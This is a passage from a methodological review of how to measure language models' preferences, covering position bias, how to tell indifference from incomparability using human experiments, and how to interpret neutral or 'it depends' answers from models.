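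*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds much larger biases in older models. It reanalyses experiments in which language models chose between texts and reports how often each model chose the first. The rates range from 11% for GPT-3.5 judging film summaries by GPT-4 to 92% for Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions by Mixtral. In the four sets of comparisons it examines most closely, position decides about 42% of the choices that involve a model's own texts and 41% of the rest.

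These figures come from particular models and tasks, so they don't show how often a current model's choices between states of the world would depend on the order of the options. A new study has to measure that rate itself.

### Three ways to treat the same answers

Suppose a researcher asks the model to choose between the kayak and the horse 100 times in each order. The model picks the kayak 95 times when the kayak comes first and 25 times when it comes second. The three common ways of treating these answers give different results.

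Averaged over both orders, the kayak gets 60% of the answers (120 of 200). This is below the 70% that Mazeika and colleagues use as their limit for low confidence, so the pair looks nearly even.

Fitting a position term means estimating the bias and removing it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does this with the regression

Δu = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR + η.

Δu is the difference between the model's internal scores for "A" and "B". Δμ is the difference between the two portfolios' expected returns, ΔR is the difference in a measure of their risk, and η is the remaining error. The constant α is the advantage that "A" would still have if the two portfolios were identical. For outcomes without numerical attributes, a difference between two fitted scores can replace the return and risk terms, as in the study by Wang and colleagues.

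For the kayak and the horse, let d be the kayak's lead without any bias. The log-odds of picking the kayak are ln(95/5) = 2.94 when it comes first and ln(25/75) = −1.10 when it comes second. Therefore

d + α = 2.94 and d − α = −1.10,

which gives d = 0.92 and α = 2.02. A lead of 0.92 corresponds to choosing the kayak 72% of the time. A full study would estimate a single α from all pairs, so this calculation assumes that the other pairs show about the same bias.

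The remaining option is to record order-dependent pairs in their own category. The kayak wins clearly in one order and the horse in the other, so the pair goes into this category and has no winner.

| Treatment | Result | How a reader would probably interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over orders | 60% for the kayak | nearly indifferent |
| Position term | 72% for the kayak | prefers the kayak |
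| Separate category | order-dependent | unsettled |

Averaging the two percentages gives a different answer from the position term because probabilities can't go above 100%. When the bias is strong, the kayak has little room to gain from coming first, so the average understates its lead. Averaging the log-odds removes a constant bias exactly, so for a single pair it gives the same answer as the position term.

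The 72% is correct only if the bias is a constant that adds to the difference in value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* states this assumption, but it may not hold. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports two runs of the same comparison on the same day in which GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% and 49% of the time. A single α can't describe both runs. The assumption also fails if the model has a gap between the kayak and the horse and chooses mostly by position when it has no preference. In that case, the position term would turn an irregularity in how the model picks into a preference for the kayak.

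Using a separate category avoids this assumption and can change a study's findings. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices involving its own product descriptions, but only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. Over all choices, its own descriptions won 63% of the time, 19.5 percentage points below the others. Among choices that were the same in both orders, they won 83% of the time, 1.9 points above the others. A reader who saw only the average over all choices would have thought that Llama disliked its own writing. Across all four sets of comparisons, however, the average difference was −2.6 points with the order-dependent choices and −2.5 points without them, so the study's overall conclusion did not depend on how those choices were treated.

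The order-dependent category mixes ties and gaps with strict preferences that are weaker than the bias. It also needs a sensible threshold. If a researcher collects 10 answers in each order and calls a pair order-dependent whenever the majority choice changes, a model that chooses between the options with equal probability will meet this criterion about 28% of the time. A statistical test of the difference between the orders is safer, but 10 answers per order give it little power. Even if the model picks an option 9 times out of 10 in one order and 4 times out of 10 in the other, the difference is not quite significant at the usual 5% level in Fisher's exact test.

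Asking about each outcome separately, as *Consider, Then Choose* does, removes the order of the options. But it also gives every outcome a number, so the resulting ranking cannot show that two outcomes are incomparable.

### What to report

The most useful data to publish are the answer counts for each pair in each order, with refusals and other invalid answers in a separate column. A study that swaps the outcomes already has these data, and publishing them lets readers apply any of the three treatments and check how position bias affects other measures, such as the cycle rate.

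For the main analysis, a study of gaps should sort pairs into four groups: those where one outcome wins in both orders, those where the answer depends on the order, those where the answers are close to even in both orders, and those with too few answers to tell. The write-up should call pairs in the middle two groups "unsettled", because calling them "indifferent" would require further evidence. The position term, α, is worth reporting alongside these groups because it shows how strong a preference the position bias could be hiding. An order-dependent pair could involve a preference of up to 88% if α is 2, but only up to 55% if α is 0.2.

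Two easy controls help interpret these answers. The study should include some pairs of identical outcomes to find out how the model answers when there is certainly a tie. It should also vary the labels independently of the positions, because swapping only the outcomes can't distinguish a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for whatever comes first. Chawla and colleagues do this by randomizing the items' labels. Mazeika and colleagues also tried other labels, such as "Red" and "Blue", and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. This suggests that labels have little effect on the overall ranking. But a ranking can stay almost the same while the answers to its closest pairs change completely, so the label check should cover the unsettled pairs separately.

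## How experiments on people have told the two apart

Economists have faced the problem of the unsettled pair in people for decades. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak described it in 1959, in an early experiment on people whose choices vary. They wrote that interpreting every reversal as indifference, and every cycle of choices as indifference among all the options in it, "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes the passage and allows ties only where an explicit theory of choice permits them. Other experimenters have changed which answers people can give or what an answer costs them.

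### Swapping one option for the other

In 2006 the economists Eliaz and Ok proposed a criterion based on choices from menus. If an agent is indifferent between two options, replacing one with the other in any menu doesn't affect the rest of the choice. If the options are incomparable, the replacement changes the rest of the choice in at least one menu.

Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give an equivalent definition in terms of strict preference. A and B are indifferent when, for every option C,

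C ≻ A if and only if C ≻ B.

Two options are incomparable when the agent prefers neither to the other but prefers some third option, C, to only one of them. For the student choosing between law and philosophy, C could be the better-paid legal job, which she prefers to the original legal job but not to philosophy. The small-improvement test is therefore a special case of this criterion. C could also be a career in medicine, if she prefers medicine to law but not to philosophy, so an experimenter does not always have to improve one of the original options.

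The result depends on which options are on the list. If the agent prefers nothing on it to law without also preferring it to philosophy, the agent will appear indifferent between the two careers even if they are incomparable. Adding options can reveal the incomparability, and further additions can't hide it again. The criterion also assumes that the experimenter knows every option the agent would accept from each menu, which a single choice doesn't show.

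### Asking people outright

A shortcut is to offer separate answers for indifference and incomparability. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if it was not, while another paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. People could rank either gamble higher or answer "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same" or "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

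It is hard to decide how to pay someone who answers "don't know". If the experimenter picks a gamble at random, people who enjoy randomness have a reason to give that answer. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used each person's answers to estimate their preferences. They then took a comparison the person had never seen and paid out the gamble that ranked higher according to the estimate. The estimate used strict preferences and ties but left out "don't know" answers, so people had a reason to give their ranking when they knew it and to answer "don't know" when they didn't.

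In this sample, 39% of people reported incompleteness at least once, and they did so in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons, or about 7%. Over the whole sample, people reported incompleteness in about 3% of comparisons.

When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% answered "exactly the same" and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". A follow-up with 200 new people hid some payoffs behind symbols. When both gambles paid $14 in one case and the same unknown amount in the other, 93% called them equal. When the unknown amounts differed, 36% answered "don't know" and 51% called the gambles equal, which is also reasonable when nothing distinguishes the two amounts. About half answered "don't know" when the payoffs were written as deliberately awkward formulas.

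The two answers also turned up in different places. Nielsen and Rigotti measured the distance between two gambles by treating their payoffs as coordinates. For comparisons with the $9/$11 gamble, the average distance was 4.7 for ties and 6.3 for gaps. For the $14/$2 gamble, it was 6.0 and 9.2. People tended to report gaps between gambles that were very different from each other. (This is distance in what the gambles pay, so two gambles can be far apart and still end up with nearly the same fitted utility.)

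Response times are weaker evidence. "Don't know" answers took 10.5 seconds on average, ties 9.7 and strict preferences 8.8, but the difference between "don't know" answers and strict preferences was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.076). When people had to choose, they spent almost the same time on pairs they had been unable to rank as on pairs where they had a strict preference.

A further check does little to tell incomparability from indifference. If someone can't rank gamble p against gamble r, she should not prefer r to a gamble that pays more than p whatever the word is. When people expressed a strict preference between r and such a better gamble, it went in the predicted direction 87% of the time. But the prediction is the same for ties, where the figure was 89%. To separate the two states, we would need to know how often people still couldn't rank the better gamble against r,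 and a percentage calculated only from strict preferences leaves those cases out.

With the direct method, some people may also have answered "exactly the same" when the gambles were merely close. They reported ties in 4.5% of comparisons and gaps in only 2% to 3%, although ties should be rarer because a gap can cover a whole range of values. The method also finds only the gaps that people know they have. Nielsen and Rigotti suspect there are many more, because 95% of people at least once stated a strict preference and then picked the other gamble when forced to choose. These reversals were most common on the questions where other people reported gaps, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83. Adding them to the reported gaps would give 98% of people incomplete preferences, but Nielsen and Rigotti accept that random variation in choice could also produce the reversals.

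The experiment also tested where the gaps come from. In the theories behind it, a person may have several utility functions u, several probability estimates π, or both, and she ranks A at least as high as B only if all of them agree:

A ≽ B if and only if E_π[u(A)] ≥ E_π[u(B)] for every u and every π.

E_π[u(A)] is A's expected utility under one such combination. Suppose someone cares only about average winnings and thinks the chance of a verb is somewhere between 30% and 40%. At 30%, the $9/$11 gamble is worth $9.60 and the $14/$2 gamble $10.40. At 40%, they are worth $9.80 and $9.20. She can't rank them, even if ten cents is added to either one.

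When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap at least once. Knowing the probability should have removed most of the gaps if unsure beliefs were the main cause. They conclude that the gaps come mostly from unsettled tastes, in this case about risk, so more information about the odds would not have closed them.

### Letting people choose several options

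Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, comes closer to the menu criterion by letting people choose as many options as they like. An earlier version, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), describes the set-up. The options were six bundles of gift cards, each worth £20, and 282 people saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles. Half had to choose at least one bundle from every menu. The others could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

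At the end, one randomly selected menu determined payment. Anyone who had chosen everything on it received a random bundle from it and the full cash reward. Anyone who had chosen only some bundles then picked one to keep, and lost part of the cash if they hadn't chosen that bundle earlier. People who had put off the choice made it at this point and received slightly less cash.

Gerasimou compares each person's answers with three rules. A utility maximizer has complete preferences and chooses every option she ranks at least as high as all the others. Under "undominated choice", a person whose preferences have gaps chooses every option that nothing else on the menu beats. Under "dominant choice", she chooses an option only if she ranks it at least as high as everything else, and defers if there is none. The table applies these rules to the student's careers, assuming that the raise in A+ is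 too small to make it beat B.

| Menu | A and B tied | Gap, undominated choice | Gap, dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | chooses both | chooses both | defers |
| A, B, A+ | chooses only A+ | chooses A+ and B | defers |

With only two options, someone who follows undominated choice answers the same way whether they are indifferent between the options or find them incomparable. The third option distinguishes the two cases because it rules out both A and B if the person is indifferent between them, but only A if they are incomparable. Deferral can reveal incomparability with just two options, but only in people who defer when they find options incomparable.

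Gerasimou measures fit by extending a standard method that counts how many decisions must be discarded before the rest obey a rule perfectly. About 55% of people fit one of the rules well. Of all subjects, 33% best matched utility maximization and 22% best matched one of the two rules with gaps. Most of the recovered rankings contained ties, and in the incomplete ones the gaps were often distinct from the ties in the way the theory predicts. Gerasimou describes this as the first empirical record of the distinction.

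These labels depend heavily on how close a fit is required. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, considered only the people who had to choose, allowed up to 15 of the 50 decisions to be discarded, and counted 72% of them as approximate utility maximizers. Simulated people who chose at random needed at least 25 discards, so none would have met this limit. The two percentages cover different groups and come from different methods, but the difference between them is still a reason not to treat 22% as a precise estimate. Nearly half of the subjects also fit none of the three rules well, and since everyone saw each menu only once, a mistake on a single menu could look like a gap in someone's preferences.

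The payment rule also has a loophole. Someone who chooses everything on a menu despite having a favourite may receive a worse bundle. But someone who chooses two bundles out of three, one slightly worse than the other, loses nothing because she can still pick the better one at the end, so an extra choice doesn't always mean that she found both bundles acceptable.

### Paying to postpone the choice

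According to Cailloux and Destercke, Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006 to count two options as incomparable whenever a person is willing to pay a small price to postpone choosing between them. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because she loses nothing by taking either option now.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer also measured the size of a gap. Take a lottery with a high prize z₂ and a low prize z₁, and compare it with a range of certain payments. Let c₁ be the payment below which the person prefers the lottery, and c₂ the payment above which she prefers the money. The measure, as Karni and Vierø report it, is

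v = (c₂ − c₁) / (z₂ − z₁).

If the lottery pays $20 or nothing, and she can't rank it against guaranteed payments between $7 and $11, then v = (11 − 7)/20 = 0.2. If her preferences are complete, c₁ and c₂ are equal and v = 0.

*Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2014) tested deferral with real goods. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could pay a small fee to put off the choice until the end of the experiment. Nielsen and Rigotti report that the goods were headsets and that 35% of people deferred at least once. The 2022 journal version finds that most people who deferred departed from utility maximization mainly by hesitating, and seldom in what they chose. A model of dominant choice with incomplete preferences describes most of them better than utility maximization does. But people could pick only one headset at a time, so the data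 cannot distinguish incomparability from indifference.

Gerasimou's design adds the option to defer. People who had this option deferred on 7.4% of menus, and about half of them deferred at least once. Their other choices were also more consistent. Utility maximization could perfectly explain the choices of 13% of this group, against 4% of the group that had to choose. Part of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* compares both groups with simulated random choosers who face the same number of choices, and concludes that forcing people to choose still makes them less consistent.

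People who could not defer also chose everything on the menu more often than those who could, on 8.5% of menus against 6.9%. This suggests that some people who would rather have put off a hard choice accepted every option instead. When no better answer is available, people may therefore say "either is fine" about options they cannot compare.

Deferral can also occur without incomparability. A person with complete preferences might pay to wait because she hopes to learn something or expects her tastes to change. Gerasimou gave people no new information about the bundles, which removes the first reason, but they still had time to think.

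### Paying for a coin flip

Karni and Vierø describe an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which people chose between a bet on an uncertain event and each of a series of lotteries with the same prizes but different known chances of winning. Each time, they could also choose a 50–50 mixture of the two, which left the choice to chance.

A utility maximizer who likes to win should be indifferent between the bet and at most one lottery in the series, because a higher chance of winning breaks the tie. Indifference therefore makes it hard to explain why someone would choose the mixture several times. She may still like mixing, perhaps as a way to hedge. To check this, Cettolin and Riedl sometimes charged a fee for keeping the mixture. Someone who values the mixture more than either option should pay a small enough fee, but someone who chose it only because she couldn't rank the options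 has no reason to pay. About half of the people chose the mixture repeatedly but refused to pay in at least some cases, the pattern expected from incomplete preferences.

Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran an experiment designed to separate three explanations for mixing: random variation in choice, a real taste for mixtures, and incomplete preferences. Random variation accounted for most of the data, and the other two explained only a small proportion. How often people randomize is therefore a poor estimate of how often their preferences are incomplete.

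Rates of indecision vary widely between experiments that ask about it in different ways. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's review, about 10% of people showed indecision in two studies from the 1980s, where the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know". In a 2015 study by Cubitt and colleagues, 87% marked at least one comparison as "not sure", but they also had to state where their choice would switch. The goods, the number of questions and the consequences all differed, so there is no single human rate to compare a language model with.

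### What these methods would need from a language model

Each method gives people a reason to answer carefully, usually money. Most of the studies of language models ask about imaginary outcomes, so the model's answer has no consequences for it. Wang and colleagues come closer to a real incentive, since their models start work on the task they choose. A researcher could extend that design so that "either" leads to a random task and "I can't rank these" excludes the pair from the preference estimate used to select a later task. These consequences would give the model a reason to answer carefully only if it prefers some tasks to others. The researcher would first have to show that it does, for example by finding tasks that it clearly prefers in both orders of presentation.

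Deferring a choice must carry a small penalty that the model would otherwise avoid. An extra page of tedious formatting might serve, provided that the model reliably picks a task without the formatting over the same task with it. The postponed choice also has to come back, most simply later in the same conversation, because a model without memory between conversations would otherwise never face it again. The experiment needs two controls: a choice between identical tasks, and a choice between a task the model likes and one it clearly dislikes. If the model accepts the penalty to postpone either of these, it has a habit of deferring, and its deferrals on unsettled pairs are then weak evidence of gaps.

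Larger menus are the easiest part to supply. The prompt can list three or more outcomes and ask for every one that the model would accept. Six outcomes give 57 menus of two or more, which is manageable, but the number roughly doubles with each outcome added, so nobody could cover the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* this way. It makes more sense to take one unsettled pair, add a few outcomes that clearly beat one of its members, and check whether they also displace the other. The order of the outcomes matters here too, and three outcomes can be listed in six orders. Some models may accept everything on every menu. Gerasimou excluded the nine people who always did that or always deferred, because their answers contained no information about their preferences, and a study of models would have to do the same.

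## Letting the model answer "equal", "it depends" or "cannot decide"

A researcher can avoid guessing what an even split means by letting the model give a neutral answer. A model that values the kayak and the horse equally could then answer "equal", and one with a gap between them could answer that it can't rank them. In the studies that tried something like this, allowing neutral answers changed the results a great deal. But the share of neutral answers ranged from almost none to 100%, depending on the model, the topic and the wording, so researchers need to check these answers too.

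### Which answers to offer

A single neutral option can't separate indifference from incomparability, because "no preference" is a correct answer in both cases. Experiments on people have offered a separate answer for each, and a study of language models can do the same. It should also let the model answer that the choice depends on the circumstances, or decline to choose, because models often respond in these ways.

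| Answer | Meaning at face value | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| "I value A and B exactly equally" | indifference | the options are only close in value, or the model has learned to call such options equal |
| "I rank neither above the other, and I don't value them equally" | a gap | the model has learned to avoid taking sides |
| "It depends on facts that the question leaves out" | a strict preference that changes with the facts | a gap, or learned caution |
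| "I decline to choose" | nothing about this pair | a rule against answering such questions |

"It depends" needs its own option because it often describes strict preferences that vary with context. A model might rank privacy above security for medical records but the reverse at an airport. It then has no answer only when the question doesn't specify the context.

The order of the answer options, including the neutral ones, should vary between questions. If "equal" is always option C, a model that favours the letter C will look indifferent. Asking about the same pairs with a forced choice is also useful, because comparing the two sets of answers helps to show what the neutral ones mean.

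### Neutral answers about values

*Mind the Gap*, the largest test so far, covers 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. It examines whether the values a model endorses in the abstract match its choices in concrete situations.

To find a model's stated values, they asked it which of two conflicting values should generally take priority. They asked about every pair of values in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. To find its revealed values, they gave it 3,000 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Each action was labelled with the values it served, and choosing it counted as a win for those values and a loss for the other action's values. They turned the wins and losses into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the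 rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are in reverse order.

In the forced-choice version, the model had to pick one of the two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers about stated values, depending on the model. The researchers left them out of both rankings.

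For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model could not give neutral answers. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about its stated values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

The rise makes sense if forced answers about some pairs of values are nearly arbitrary. A model that has to choose between two values it doesn't clearly rank will still pick one, but its pick may have little to do with its choices in the dilemmas. Leaving out such pairs keeps the comparisons that do predict those choices. This would help whether the omitted values were equal, incomparable or ranked differently depending on the circumstances.

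The collapse is harder to interpret. A model that gives neutral answers to 95% of the dilemmas leaves only 150 for ranking 16 values. Those 150 are also an unusual sample, because something about them led the model to take a side when it usually doesn't. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect a lack of usable data, even if the model's stated values influence its choices.

The answer format also affects whether more capable models look more consistent. When models could give neutral answers only in the stated part, the correlation between stated and revealed values was higher for more capable models (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models, p = 0.02, although the linear correlation was not significant). This pattern did not appear when models had to choose in both parts.

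*Mind the Gap* pools the two neutral answers into one "neutrality rate", which is the main problem for someone looking for gaps. An "equal" answer expresses indifference, while "depends" may indicate a gap, so pooling them discards the distinction. The data still contain part of it. A chart in the paper shows the two answers separately, and models differ in which one they use. Gemma-3-4B chose "equal" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "depends". The answers are public, so others could analyse the two separately.

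Even a separate count would not isolate gaps, because the last option read "It depends / I cannot decide", with small variations. A model with a firm preference in every concrete case would choose it, and so would a model that could not rank the two values in any case. The neutral options were also always third and fourth in the list. Another model sorted all the replies into the four categories, so refusals had no category of their own.

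### Countries' lives on two scales

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether a neutral option would change the best-known result of *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their country. It used the same 11 countries and asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one with saving a person from another.

One scale had four possible answers, with GPT-4o strongly or somewhat preferring either option. The other scale added "No preference" in the middle. Khan and colleagues asked about every pair of countries in both orders, three times each, giving 330 answers per scale. They then averaged the ratings for each country.

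The 4-point scale produced a ranking of countries, as *Utility Engineering* had. On the 5-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries got the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o values lives equally when it can say so, and that the ranking comes largely from forcing a choice. They averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment bears on whether there is a ranking but not on how large the differences between countries are.

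The experiment shows that researchers who report the forced ranking should also report what happens when the model may decline to rank. But an answer of "No preference" doesn't establish that the model values the two lives equally. An agent that could not compare the lives would give the same answer, and so would a model that had learned never to rank people by nationality.

GPT-4o probably didn't produce the forced ranking of countries by picking at random on the 4-point scale, since Mazeika and colleagues also found unequal values by a different method. It may have a weak preference that it doesn't report when it can avoid the question. Or it may have no preference and break ties by some irrelevant feature, such as how often a country's name appeared in its training data. The results from the two scales can't distinguish these possibilities.

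Small format changes affected other judgments in the same study. Khan and colleagues rewrote job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and had models rate them. Changing the number of points on the scale significantly shifted the ratings on five of six such cultural dimensions, and asking for reasons before the rating did so on three. A study that adds neutral options should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same, including whether it asks for reasons first.

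### Recognizing incomparability in someone else's preferences

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested a related skill by giving models a description of someone's preferences and asking questions that sometimes couldn't be answered from it. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B.

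In one task, the model received a person's ranking of single items and had to infer which of two bundles the person preferred. Suppose someone ranks pizza above sushi, sushi above tacos, and tacos above soup. She should prefer pizza and tacos to sushi and soup, because she ranks pizza above sushi and tacos above soup. But the ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers pizza and soup to sushi and tacos, because the first bundle contains both her favourite and her least favourite item.

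When one bundle was better item by item, the models almost always identified it. When neither was, they correctly answered that they couldn't decide in only 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking. Nearly all the other answers picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle had more than 20 items. The models seldom mentioned that they were assuming this rule. Counting the answers that did mention it as correct raised the success rate by at most 17 percentage points.

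Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models lists of a person's pairwise preferences among 100 items, such as "a over b" and "b over c". If a chain of these statements connects two items, the person's preference between them follows by transitivity. Otherwise the items are incomparable given the list. Some questions were open-ended and others were multiple choice, with "not enough information to decide" as an option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for lists of 150 statements, where a long chain connected the comparable items.

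| Model | Comparable, open | Comparable, multiple choice | Incomparable, open | Incomparable, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 10 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The explicit option clearly improved the answers of Gemini, which began to identify every incomparable pair and made no new mistakes. Claude also began to identify them all, but it chose the same option for many pairs whose order the list did determine. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS rarely found a chain that existed, so their excellent results on incomparable pairs are misleading.

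A neutral answer is therefore stronger evidence from some models than from others. Suppose that half of the pairs are comparable and half are not, and that all of Claude's mistakes on comparable pairs were neutral answers. Claude would give a neutral answer to 100% of the incomparable pairs and 67% of the comparable ones, so only about 60% of its neutral answers would be correct. All of Gemini's would be correct. A researcher can estimate how often a model's neutral answers are correct only by including pairs whose correct answer is known.

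These results concern a model's reasoning about another person's preferences, which the researcher has written down, so each question has a correct answer that follows from the text. Questions about the model's own preferences have no such text or answer key. A model could do well or badly on the written questions whether or not its own ranking has gaps. "Not enough information" also differs from incomparability, because the person who likes pizza best may well prefer one of the two bundles, and the model hasn't been told which.

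The results suggest how a forced choice could hide gaps in a model's own preferences. A model that fills in a person's missing preferences by looking for the best single item might compare its own options the same way, choosing whichever has the best single feature. Its answers would then be consistent across repetitions and look like a strict preference.

A smaller test by Hosseini and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked whether an item was among a person's top choices when the cut-off fell inside a tie, so the answer was unclear. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time and "yes" otherwise. In another version, it had to list the top choices first and could then answer only "yes" or "no", and it answered "yes" 90% of the time. Most of the "uncertain" answers therefore became "yes", whereas choosing at random would have split them about evenly between "yes" and "no".

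### Ties should thin out with distance

Neutral answers are more informative when a researcher looks at which pairs receive them. If a model answers "equal" because two options are close in value, it should do so less often as the options get further apart. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to describe this pattern.

Give each option a positive strength s, which corresponds to e^θ in the Bradley-Terry formula. Davidson's model then adds a parameter ν for ties:

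P(i ≻ j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i·s_j))

P(tie) = ν√(s_i·s_j) / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i·s_j)).

If ν is 0, there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If ν is 1 and the two options are equally strong, the probability of a tie is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or one third. If ν is 1 and one option is nine times as strong as the other, the square root of 9 × 1 is 3, so the probability of a tie is 3/(9 + 1 + 3), or 23%. The stronger option wins 69% of the time and the weaker one 8%. The ratio of their wins is 9 to 1 whatever the value of ν.

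| Ratio of strengths | Ties if ν = 1 | Ties if ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 9 to 1 | 23% | 55% |
| 100 to 1 | 9% | 28% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 1% | 4% |

A larger ν means more ties at every distance, but ties still become rarer as the distance grows. If the statistical model fits, dividing the share of ties by the square root of the product of the two decisive shares should give the same ν for every pair. Suppose a language model compares the kayak with the horse and gives 30% of its answers to each and 40% to "equal". Then ν is 0.4/0.3, or 1.33. When it compares the kayak with a bicycle, 59% of its answers favour the kayak, 1% favour the bicycle, and 40% are again "equal". With a ν of 1.33, a ratio of 59 to 1 should produce only 15% ties, and near-equality can't easily explain the other 25%.

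With real data, the weaker option in a pair will often get no answers, which makes the calculation for that pair break down. It's better to fit one ν to all pairs and then check whether the prediction errors grow with the distance between the options. The distances should come from separate forced choices, so that the neutral answers don't affect them.

In Davidson's model, a tie means that two options are about equal, since the formula allows ties between options of different strengths. The model therefore describes how a nearly indifferent agent answers, including its mistakes.

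If neutral answers don't become rarer as the options differ more in overall value, this suggests something other than near-equality, such as gaps, missing information or a habit of caution. But gaps can also produce neutral answers that become rarer. The student described earlier ranks one career above another only if it is at least as good on both income and interest. If many careers have scores on each, spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, she can't rank any pair with the same total score. She is unable to rank 69% of pairs whose totals differ by 0.25, and 43% of pairs whose totals differ by 0.5. She can rank every pair whose totals differ by 1 or more, because a career that far ahead overall can't be behind on either score.

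For this reason, a study should plot "equal" and "can't rank" answers against distance separately. If both fall at the same rate, the model may be using the two labels interchangeably. If "equal" answers cluster at very short distances while "can't rank" answers extend much further, the labels correspond more closely to indifference and gaps, respectively. Either answer when comparing a kayak with an asteroid impact suggests a habit, since the model very probably prefers one to the other.

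The test has little power when a model is neutral about everything. GPT-4o's neutral answers on the 5-point scale did not become any less common along the ranking from the 4-point scale. But if ν were 198, the tie rate would fall only from 99% at equal strength to 98% at a strength ratio of 9 to 1, and that drop would be hard to distinguish from a flat rate with 330 answers.

### Trained caution

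Developers train models to be careful with contested questions, so a neutral answer may come from that training and reveal little about how the model would choose. Differences between model families in *Mind the Gap* fit this explanation. Llama models took a side on most of the dilemmas, while several Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them.

Neutrality also depends heavily on the topic. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney and offered "flip a coin" as a third answer. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the coin flip fairly often in every scenario, but models, including GPT-4o, hardly ever did. GPT-4o refused to rank lives by nationality but readily ranked them by features such as age. Its training may have taught it not to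 choose between people by nationality, although the two studies also differ in many other ways.

Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Models still rarely chose the neutral answer, though Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it more often with some wordings than with others. A coin flip is also ambiguous, because it is a reasonable choice both for someone who is indifferent between the patients and for someone who can't rank them.

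They then showed that a small amount of training can create neutral answers. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had sometimes chosen to flip the coin. None of the models had chosen the coin flip before training, but all often did afterwards. However, more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

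These error rates look worse than they are, because different people flip the coin in different cases. If everyone flipped at random a quarter of the time, a model that had learned this rate perfectly would still be wrong about 75% of its own flips. But the experiment shows that a model can learn how often to be neutral without learning much about which cases to be neutral in. So a high rate of neutral answers is not evidence that the model has compared the options.

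A neutral answer can be true even if training produced it. People's preferences also have causes, and a model whose training has left it unable to rank two outcomes does have a gap. The objection matters when training has changed what the model reports but not what it chooses. The best check is to give the model the same pairs as forced choices. If it answers "equal" but picks the kayak 95 times out of 100 in both orders, the two results conflict, and the pair shouldn't count as a tie or a gap until something else explains the forced answers.

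Control questions can show whether a model gives neutral answers out of habit. Some of these questions should have an obvious answer, such as whether to save ten people or one person from the same country. The share of neutral answers to them gives an estimate of how often the model avoids choosing for no good reason. Pairs of identical options also help, because a model that answers "it depends" about two identical kayaks is not using the labels as intended.

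The pairs should include harmless subjects as well as sensitive ones. A model that gives neutral answers about nationality or religion but readily ranks holidays and hobbies probably has a rule about the sensitive subjects. For open-weight models, a researcher can also compare versions from before and after the model was trained as an assistant. If the neutral answers appear only in the later version but the forced choices stay the same, the training probably changed only how the model reports its preferences. Early versions often follow instructions poorly, so the forced choices are more reliable than the neutral answers for this comparison.

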